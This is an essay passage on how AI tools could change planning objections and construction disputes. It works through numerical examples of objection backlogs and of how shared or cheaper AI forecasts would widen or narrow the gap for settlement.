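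### When every side has an AI planner

Opponents of projects can use AI too. In 2025 a British service called Objector started selling AI-assisted objections to planning applications for as little as £45. A resident who would once have needed a planning consultant can now cite the relevant policies in an evening. Some of those objections will be right, and residents who point out a flooding risk before construction may save the builder years of rework.

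Officials still have to read every objection to a project, so AI could lengthen delays if it increases the number of objections more than it speeds up their review. Suppose a planning authority receives 40 objections a month and can deal with 50. If AI triples the number of objections to 120 and doubles the staff's capacity to 100, the backlog grows by 20 a month, and after a year a new objection waits about ten weeks. AI could group the 120 letters into perhaps 15 separate points, which would help more than reading each letter quickly. But the authority would have to trust the grouping, and a court might later ask whether officials had considered an objection that the software left out.

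Disputes over money work differently, because both sides can settle. Suppose a contractor claims €100 million from an owner and each would spend €10 million on a lawsuit. The contractor thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it wants at least €60 million to settle. The owner puts the chance at 40% and will pay no more than €50 million, so they go to court. If AI gave both the same estimate of 55%, the contractor would accept €45 million and the owner would pay up to €65 million, so they could settle.

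AI could also make lawsuits cheaper, which would make settlement harder. If each side's costs fall to €1 million while they still disagree about the odds, the contractor wants €69 million and the owner offers €41 million, so the gap grows from €10 million to €28 million. AI would therefore reduce litigation if it brought the two sides' expectations together, and increase it if each side used a system whose forecasts were biased in its favor. Contracts could help bring expectations together by giving both parties the same project records and a neutral forecast.

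Lawsuits about who pays often continue after a project opens, as in Seattle, when they can no longer delay it. Objections raised before construction can stop a project altogether. Some opponents want delay because a developer who is paying interest may give up. A shared forecast won't persuade them to settle, because they would only learn from it how well their strategy is working.

Governments could limit how many rounds of objections each side gets, or set deadlines for decisions. AI would make short deadlines more reasonable, because both sides could prepare a full case in days. The judge or planning committee would still need time to understand both cases. Letting AI summarise the evidence and draft the decision could make the process much faster, but the losing side could then argue in court that no person had really made the decision.
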